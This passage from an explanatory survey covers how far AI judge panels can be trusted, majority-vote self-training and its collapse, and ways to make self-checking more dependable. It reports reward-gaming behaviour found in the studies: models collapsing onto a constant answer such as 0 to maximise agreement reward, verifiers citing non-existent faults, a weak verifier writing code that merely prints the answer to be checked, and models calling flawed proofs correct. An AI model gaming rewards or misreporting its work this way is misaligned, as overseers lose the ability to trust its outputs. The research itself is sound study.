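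Using judges from different model families made little difference here either. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most correlated pairs each combined two families. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the questions from those people disagreed on most, where the majority label may be little more than the most popular opinion. But on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

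The comparison with the best judge also understates the panel's usefulness a little, because a developer needs an answer key to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges' average accuracy was about 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. A vote is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge is best, though it adds far less certainty than one might expect from nine opinions.

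Later studies mostly agree that a panel of models is worth only a few independent votes, but they disagree about whether panels are useful. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges still provided only about two votes on the same three kinds of sentence task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations checking product data was worth about 2.6 votes but still beat every one of its members.

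That panel combined different models with different prompts. Its errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one test, so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth little more than one. The same study found that mixing families didn't make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

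Accuracy and diversity can sometimes improve together. In the 32-judge study, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with much weaker ones could increase both a panel's accuracy and its effective size. The strong judges largely duplicated one another, so the panel lost little when one was removed. A weaker judge made things worse in the earlier calculation because that panel had only two members and the new judge made errors twice as often.

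The effective number of votes can also fail to reflect a useful change. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one of seven judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but its effective number of votes didn't measurably change. All of the improvement came from close votes, the only ones where replacing one judge can change the result. These cases have little effect on an average over all questions.

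### Do judges of a different kind make different mistakes?

A judge that works differently might be more independent than another chatbot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The paper compared them with fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments. Each judgment applied one criterion from a rubric, a list of standards for marking work such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

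The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would happen anyway if, for example, every judge marked more harshly than people do. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other work with the same criterion and the same human mark. Based on those counts, they expected only 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's error. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected. The companies' more expensive models repeated Jev's errors almost as often as the cheap ones did.

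Of Jev's 72 confident errors on work that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the models' rubrics, so that all the judges lacked the same information. The researchers can't distinguish either explanation from shared training.

The overlap limits the accuracy of a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. Such a system can beat the better judge only on cases where the cheap judge is right and the better one is wrong, and there were few such cases. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. It still cut costs, often by more than half.

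*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap between models' errors. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of longer tasks. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, and each judge is wrong 20% of the time, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1 to 0.2.

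Part of the difference seems to come from how strict the judges were. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while other judges were more lenient. A strict judge mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by approving bad work, so they will rarely be wrong on the same case. To find out how often both would approve the same bad work, a developer needs to measure their errors on bad work separately, as in the formula for joint acceptance, because this kind of low overlap doesn't show it.

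## What happens when a model trains on labels it gave itself?

Different models often make the same errors, and repeated answers from one model share even more of them. Developers still train a model on its own answers when they have no answer key. They ask it the same question several times and treat its most common answer, called the majority-vote label, as correct. This answer can win with far less than half of the votes. Unlike in STaR, the model supplies the answers as well as the reasoning.

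One round of majority-vote training usually works like this:

1. A program picks a batch of questions without answers.
2. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
3. The program takes the most common final answer to each question as its label.
4. Every attempt that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
5. A reinforcement-learning update changes the model's weights. Attempts with above-average rewards for their question become more likely, and the others become less likely.
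6. The updated model answers the next batch and so produces the next labels.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used a vote among sampled rationales only to get more accurate answers, but suggested that the method could also generate training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this with the largest PaLM model in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had the model write 32 rationales for each training question, then fine-tuned it on all those that ended in the most common answer. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and leaves a 20% tip. Two rationales reach the correct total of $108. A third leaves out the appetiser and reaches $96, so the vote excludes it from the training data.

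Before this training, PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K with single answers and 74.4% with a vote. Afterwards, it scored 82.1% with a vote. When the most common answer was wrong, fewer rationales tended to lead to it, so wrong labels added relatively few training examples. All the labels came from the original model. Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes a new vote among the current model's answers at every step.

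### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model tries ten times to work out how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. Six attempts multiply 4 by 6 and answer 24, three correctly answer 8, and one stops after converting feet to inches and answers 48. The table compares the rewards from the vote with those from an answer key. The update depends on how far each reward is from the average reward for the question, which is 0.6 with the vote and 0.3 with the key.

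| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Difference from average | Reward from the key | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 8 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.7 |
| 48 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |

Only the attempt that ended in 48 gets the correct reward. Taken alone, this update makes 24 more likely and 8 less likely, so 24 may win the next vote by more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes each round in this way, and proposes using tools to check answers before the vote. The three correct rationales don't affect the label, however good they are. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding such information.

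Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote among 11 samples picks the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish majority votes that are wrong because the model tends to give a wrong answer from those that are wrong by chance in a small sample. A developer generally can't detect a wrong tendency without outside information, so the paper's training method deals only with chance errors, by making more cautious updates when the sampled answers show little agreement. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

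### How much models gained

Majority-vote training produced much better results than the wire example suggests. Going by that example, it should at best make a model more certain of what it already believes. Zuo and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times for the vote and used 32 of the answers for training. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. The average also includes AMC, another mathematics competition.

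| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 | 32.4 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers were more accurate than a vote among 64 of its answers before training. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so their scores are hard to compare with ordinary test results. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests whose questions it hadn't trained on.

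Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish a response properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, so something besides the mathematics must have been lowering its score on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%.

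Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Its wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly got a reward of 0. In the wire example, most of the wrong answers were the same, and nine of the ten rewards were wrong.

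If a model gets 13% of its answers right, a program that never gave a reward would be correct 87% of the time and would teach the model nothing. The 92% figure therefore matters less than whether the few correct answers get a reward.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared training a model on answers chosen by a vote among its own samples with training it on the real answers to the same test questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B started at 7.5% and reached 22.1% with votes and 62.7% with the real answers. The 62.7% score isn't a fair measure of reasoning, because the model may have learned the answers. But during training, agreement among the model's samples rose much faster with votes than with real answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

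### Collapse onto a constant answer

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the highest possible reward without solving anything. If it answers 0 to every question, its answers always agree.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed a collapse of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions per step, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets they used, and with two of them it essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with an answer key.

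On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with an answer key. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions each, before the model had gone through the whole set once. Accuracy then collapsed while the model's reward suddenly jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. With an answer key, accuracy kept improving gradually. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets, the MATH training problems, when training went on for more than two passes.

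In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, using the most common answer among the model's 16 attempts at each question as the label. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against a resistance that grows with speed. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses got the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

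These two rationales suggest that the model could still solve at least some problems after it stopped reporting the solutions. The text Shafayat and colleagues describe was closer to gibberish, so collapse can also destroy the reasoning. Either way, the reward and the agreement among samples don't reveal the collapse, because both are higher than ever.

Collapse was common in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues. Among the models they trained with majority votes, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, improved and kept its gains. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics as its reward rose.

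### What delayed the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three measures that helped.

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The team could therefore find a good stopping point by checking accuracy on just 1% of the DAPO problems, which it had set aside with their answers.
- **Fixing the labels.** When the original model supplied all the labels in advance, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A model that answers 0 to everything then gets a reward only where the original model's most common answer was 0.
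- **Choosing easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse through three full passes, which is about as many steps as one pass through the whole set. Accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with an answer key. The team could pick the easy questions without known answers, by choosing those with the most agreement.

Training on a very small question set also seems to protect a model from a collapse in accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model's attempts at nearly every question soon agreed, but accuracy didn't collapse. Once all the attempts at a question agree, they all get the average reward, so the question no longer changes the weights. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's attempts still differ, and the model can remove those differences by giving the same answer to every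 question. TTRL also trains on small test sets, which may be why it did so well.

The effect of majority-vote training also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.2 3B benefited after Rahman and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and it benefited most when it had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't produce these gains.

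### Why many wrong labels do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines why majority-vote training works as well as it does before it fails. Excluding TTRL, which trained on its test questions, majority-vote training achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from training with an answer key in the published comparisons the paper collected. The vote contains no information about a question beyond what is already in the model's own answers. Yet after TTRL training, a vote among 64 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers scored 85.2% on MATH-500, up from 66.4%, so the majority answer must have changed on many questions.

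Their explanation is that a model doesn't learn each question separately. Every update changes weights that the model uses for all questions. We can picture an update as an arrow, whose direction says how to change the weights and whose length says how much. Each question contributes a small arrow, and the batch's update is their sum. The gold update is the sum that an answer key would give. The majority-vote update is the sum that the vote gives for the same attempts. The two differ only because of questions on which the most common answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

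majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + sideways part

The sideways part is at right angles to the gold update. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. If β is 0.1, the model moves 90% as far in the right direction, which is much like learning a little more slowly. The misdirection, R, is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. Unlike shrinkage, misdirection moves the model in a direction that training on the answer key would not.

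Suppose the model misreads the wire problem in one way and a problem about train times in another. The two wrong labels then push the weights in unrelated directions, and the pushes largely cancel when many such errors add up. But if the model ignores units in every problem, hundreds of wrong labels push in the same direction. The formula for misdirection expresses this difference:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

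Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. s_e is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, and s_g is the typical size of one question's contribution to the gold update. The alignment ρ_e measures how much the errors point in the same direction as each other on average, and ρ_g measures the same for the gold contributions. An alignment of 0 means no common direction, and 1 means they are identical.

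Suppose that 30% of labels are wrong, the two sizes are equal, and the gold contributions have an alignment of 0.02. For a batch of 256 questions with unaligned errors, R² is 0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.02), or about 0.049, so R is 0.22 and the sideways part is 22% as long as the gold update. The table gives results for other batch sizes and for errors that are as well aligned as the gold contributions. All these inputs are made up, although 0.02 is close to an alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured.

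| Questions in the batch | R with unaligned errors | R with errors aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A large enough batch makes misdirection as small as we like when errors are unaligned, even if most labels are wrong. If the errors are aligned, no batch size can bring R below ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g), which is 0.30 here.

### Random errors and shared errors

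To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues measured the contributions of individual questions in real models. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold contributions had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and about 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards.

A wrong label also had little effect on its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question itself. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct attempt. The majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label. Similarly, the wire problem's label could be 24 while other questions in the batch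 made the model more likely to answer 8.

The team then compared the direction of the gold update with the direction that other rewards would give in a very large batch. They estimated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they are broadly opposite. For majority votes, the estimates were between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Values above 1 are due to sampling error.

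In the most direct test of the theory, the team used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base but corrupted some of the rewards from the answer key. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a single rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by the length rule |
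|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random flips didn't change the update's direction, while the length rule pushed the model towards shorter responses on every question and eventually turned the update away from the gold one. According to the team's theory, random flips would still slow learning, because flipping 30% of rewards makes the expected update 60% shorter.

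This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. But a random flip affects one response at a time, whereas a wrong majority label rewards every attempt that made the same mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to the second situation by replacing some correct labels with each model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of labels wrong, but Llama models got clearly worse at 50%. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that the models were memorising the labels. The number of errors therefore still matters for some models, at least when they train on the same questions repeatedly.

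The comparison by Wilson and colleagues also leaves out questions on which the answer key gives every attempt the same reward, because the gold update then has no direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of the 256 questions. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the answer key produces no update, but a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Including all 256 questions raised misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The estimated cosine for a very large batch hardly changed, at 0.985, so these errors also seem to cancel, but they are substantial in a batch of ordinary size.

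### How good steps can lead to a bad result

These measurements describe single updates. To compare whole training runs, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics questions, once with majority votes as labels and once with an answer key. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. So training on votes made the model give its most common answer more reliably, but did less than the key to make that answer right. Still, of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong, the most common answer was right on 13 after training on votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

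The two runs can diverge partly because small errors add up. If the errors at different steps were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and their total would grow like the distance covered in a random walk. Over the nine steps the team examined, the total grew slightly faster than that. The errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates. This shared direction is slight, but it can matter over hundreds of training steps.

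The errors may also become more alike as training goes on. At first, the model's wrong answers to different questions have little in common. But if it starts to answer 0 to several unrelated questions, the vote rewards the same habit on all of them. The errors then share a direction, so a larger batch doesn't help. This would explain how a vote can match an answer key closely for many steps and then lead to a sudden collapse. Nobody has measured this directly, because Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps. They also didn't analyse the stage after step 15, when the model's answers began to grow much more random.

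Their runs were also too short to show whether a collapse would have followed. In 26 steps of 256 questions, the model saw about 6,700 questions, roughly as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when its accuracy peaked. The earlier experiment used only 16 questions per step. In the illustrative table, a batch of that size has a misdirection of about 0.5 even when errors are unaligned. Unaligned errors would still tend to cancel over many steps, so small batches alone probably don't explain the collapse.

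The two studies disagree about whether fixed labels work as well as fresh ones. Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy from the original model's labels and from fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, the original model's labels produced 63% of the gold update and fresh labels produced 98%, although the two sets were almost equally accurate. Fixed labels may make training slower but more stable. The model learns less from them at each step, but they can't change to match it if it starts giving the same answer to every question.

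It's also unclear how far the theory extends beyond the setting Wilson and colleagues tested. All their training runs used one small Qwen model and mathematics problems, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They expect majority votes to do worst where many questions invite the same misconception, but they didn't test this. For example, a model that regularly ignores units would mislabel the wire problem and every similar problem in the same way, so a larger batch would just add more wrong labels.

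## What makes self-checking and self-generated examples more dependable?

A model checking its own work draws mostly on the same knowledge it used to produce that work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A verifier from another model family adds some independence, though often not much. The table lists what five other remedies add and what each still misses.

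| Remedy | Information it adds | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to check | Known answers or experts' marks, during training only | Mistakes like those in the training examples | Mistakes that the training examples lacked or mislabelled |
| Dividing reasoning into steps | None | The faulty step in a solution known to be wrong | Wrong solutions that pass the check |
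| Running code | The result of a computation | Slips in calculation | Misreadings of the question |
| Formal proof checking | A verdict on every logical step | Any invalid step | A theorem that differs from the one intended |
| Auditing a sample | A person's judgment | Common errors | Rare errors, and ones the person overlooks |

### Training a model to check

Developers can train a model to judge answers much as they train it to produce them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does this with three small Qwen2.5 models and the DAPO mathematics problems.

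1. The model answers each question in a batch eight times.
2. A program compares the answers with an answer key and labels each one right or wrong.
3. The program drops malformed answers and any question that the model got wrong every time. From the rest, it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many questions.
4. The model sees a question with one of its answers and judges whether the answer is right. It gets a reward if its verdict matches the label.

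The model never gets a reward for solving a problem. For comparison, the team trained another copy of each model in the usual way, with rewards for right answers. The table gives each copy's accuracy in judging another model's solutions, its average accuracy on six problem-solving tests, and the average length of its solutions.

| Model and training | Checking (%) | Solving (%) | Tokens per solution |
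|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, trained to solve | 46.0 | 20.2 | 1,604 |
| 1.5 billion weights, trained to check | 62.3 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion weights, trained to solve | 55.2 | 28.5 | 3,273 |
| 3 billion weights, trained to check | 65.7 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion weights, trained to solve | 68.8 | 38.9 | 4,458 |
| 7 billion weights, trained to check | 69.5 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. But their advantage in checking almost disappeared in the largest model tested. Although average scores were similar, training to check led to worse results on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the largest model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to check. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave that model its best average, 40.3%, but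 required more computation.

This training probably helps least with the errors that matter most here, which are the ones the model repeats on every attempt. If all eight attempts at cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces end in 24, the program drops the question, so the model never trains on a label marking 24 as wrong. The labels also depend only on final answers, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer counts as correct.

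### Learning from experts' marks

A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark model-written proofs on a range of topics. A complete proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its mark, rewarding it more the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' mark.

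A verifier can exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the mathematicians also rated the verifier's criticisms, and the team used those ratings to train a "meta-verifier", which judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the mark. Including its judgment in the reward raised the criticisms' average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so some of the increase may come from criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly but that aren't actually better.

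The team next trained a model to write proofs and assess them in the same response. Without special training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's mark at 0.76 and the accuracy of the model's assessment at 0.24. If a proof has a fatal flaw, the model earns nothing for calling it complete, but 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and giving itself a 0. It earns the full 1 for a complete proof that it assesses correctly.

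The labels first came from the mathematicians' marks, but harder proofs took longer to mark. An automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians' marking in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked any faults it reported. A proof got a low mark if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the critical reports, and a 1 if no report contained a genuine fault. Shao and colleagues state that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures. A flawed proof would still get a 1 if the verifier missed the flaw every time, just as a wrong answer wins a majority vote if a model gives it every time.

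The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked its proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's grading. Getting them took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision, each of which could produce 512 new proofs.

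### Finding the faulty step

Knowing that a solution is wrong doesn't tell a model where to start again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a method in which models write one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each. When a solution is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and a program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining steps.

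The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion weights and used an answer key to tell them which of their solutions were wrong. The models corrected 34% more of these solutions when they worked in separate steps than when they looked for the error in continuous text. Depending on the model, they removed the first error in 36% to 90% of cases with separate steps, compared with 17% to 67% with continuous text. Removing it mattered because a new attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often when no error remained in the text before it. Three Claude models identified where the first error was, but all three agreed only 68% of the time, so the removal rates are approximate.

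Dividing the reasoning adds no information about whether the answer is right. MirageCheck has the same limit, although it makes the check easier by asking about a single visible detail. When the models had to judge their own solutions without an answer key, they corrected only 10.8% of the wrong ones and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By the earlier formula for revision, those rates raise accuracy only for a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73%. The models also became worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds.

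### Running code

A model's answer can be checked by running code instead of asking a model to judge it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* applies this to majority-vote training, where a wrong answer can become the label if it is the most common one. A verifier model reads the question and one of the solver's rationales, then writes a short Python program to work out the answer. If the program's output matches the rationale's answer, that rationale counts as more than one vote. Five votes worked best in the paper's tests.

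In the earlier example of ten attempts at the wire problem, six answered 24, three correctly answered 8 and one answered 48. If the programs confirm only the three correct attempts, 8 wins by 15 votes to 6. If they confirm only one of those three, 8 still wins by 7 votes to 6.

But the verifier has to turn the question into code, and it can misread the question as easily as the solver did. If it writes a program that multiplies 4 by 6, the program runs, prints 24 and confirms all six wrong attempts, which gives 24 a total of 30 votes. Running the program ensures that the multiplication is right, but it doesn't reveal that the wire's length is in feet and the pieces are in inches. The team told the verifier to work from the question without assuming the rationale was right. This should make copying less likely, but the medical-image models often repeated their mistakes even when they couldn't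 see their first answers.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did with both kinds of vote, as percent accuracy.

| Problems | Before training | Ordinary votes | Code-weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 33.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 36.3 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 32.5 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| MATH-500, level 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
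| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |

The team reports that the relative gain grew with difficulty, but in percentage points it was about the same on the three hardest levels of MATH-500. The larger gain on AIME amounts to one and a half questions out of 30. Still, code-weighted votes did better in all 15 combinations of model and test, so the improvement, though modest, is probably real.

A separate verifier wasn't always necessary. Qwen3-4B scored 36.4% on AIME with ordinary votes, 39.8% when it wrote the checking programs itself, and 40.0% when another model wrote them. But the verifier needs some programming skill. One with only 0.5 billion weights lowered average accuracy from 15.7% to 14.3%, often because it wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to check. Even the usual verifier was right only about 73% of the time, which is why giving confirmed attempts extra votes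 worked better than discarding all the unconfirmed ones.

With 64 attempts per question, the programs increased the number of tokens by 61% and the training time by 26%. With 16 attempts, the method used 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64 attempts and still scored 20.0% on AIME.

The largest gain was on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical conditions, and a program called Z3 checked whether they could all be true at once. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on ordinary votes lowered it to 48.6%. These puzzles suit this check unusually well because every sentence translates almost directly into logic.

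### Formal proof checkers

Proof checkers extend this approach to entire arguments. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof with nothing left implicit. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The same rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

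*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions one example, a November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is 1/2. People can trust such a proof without following the AI's reasoning if they trust Lean's kernel, confirm that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list, and check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should.

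If someone had mistakenly written the theorem to cover only zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no such zeros. Lean would then accept a short proof that had nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check the statement of a famous problem against its standard form. But when a model translates thousands of ordinary questions into Lean, a person would have to check each translation.

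Lean can check mathematics and programs that have an exact specification. It can't check whether an X-ray shows fluid around a lung, whether a historical account is accurate, or whether a legal argument should persuade a judge, because those answers don't follow from axioms. People can state some of the reasoning formally, but they still need evidence for the facts it starts from.

### Judging research proposals

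Research proposals have no such checker either, and experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for revised scores that a researcher felt very confident about. For the final test, the team kept 92 comparisons with a large score gap. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice in 77% of the comparisons they could check. The 77% measures agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

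The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Even that score could be luck, because a model that guessed would score 60% or more about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 19 guessing models would do so is roughly 40%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so broad ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

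Baig and colleagues identified some biases in the models. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers did have only six minutes per proposal before the discussions (90 minutes for 15 proposals).

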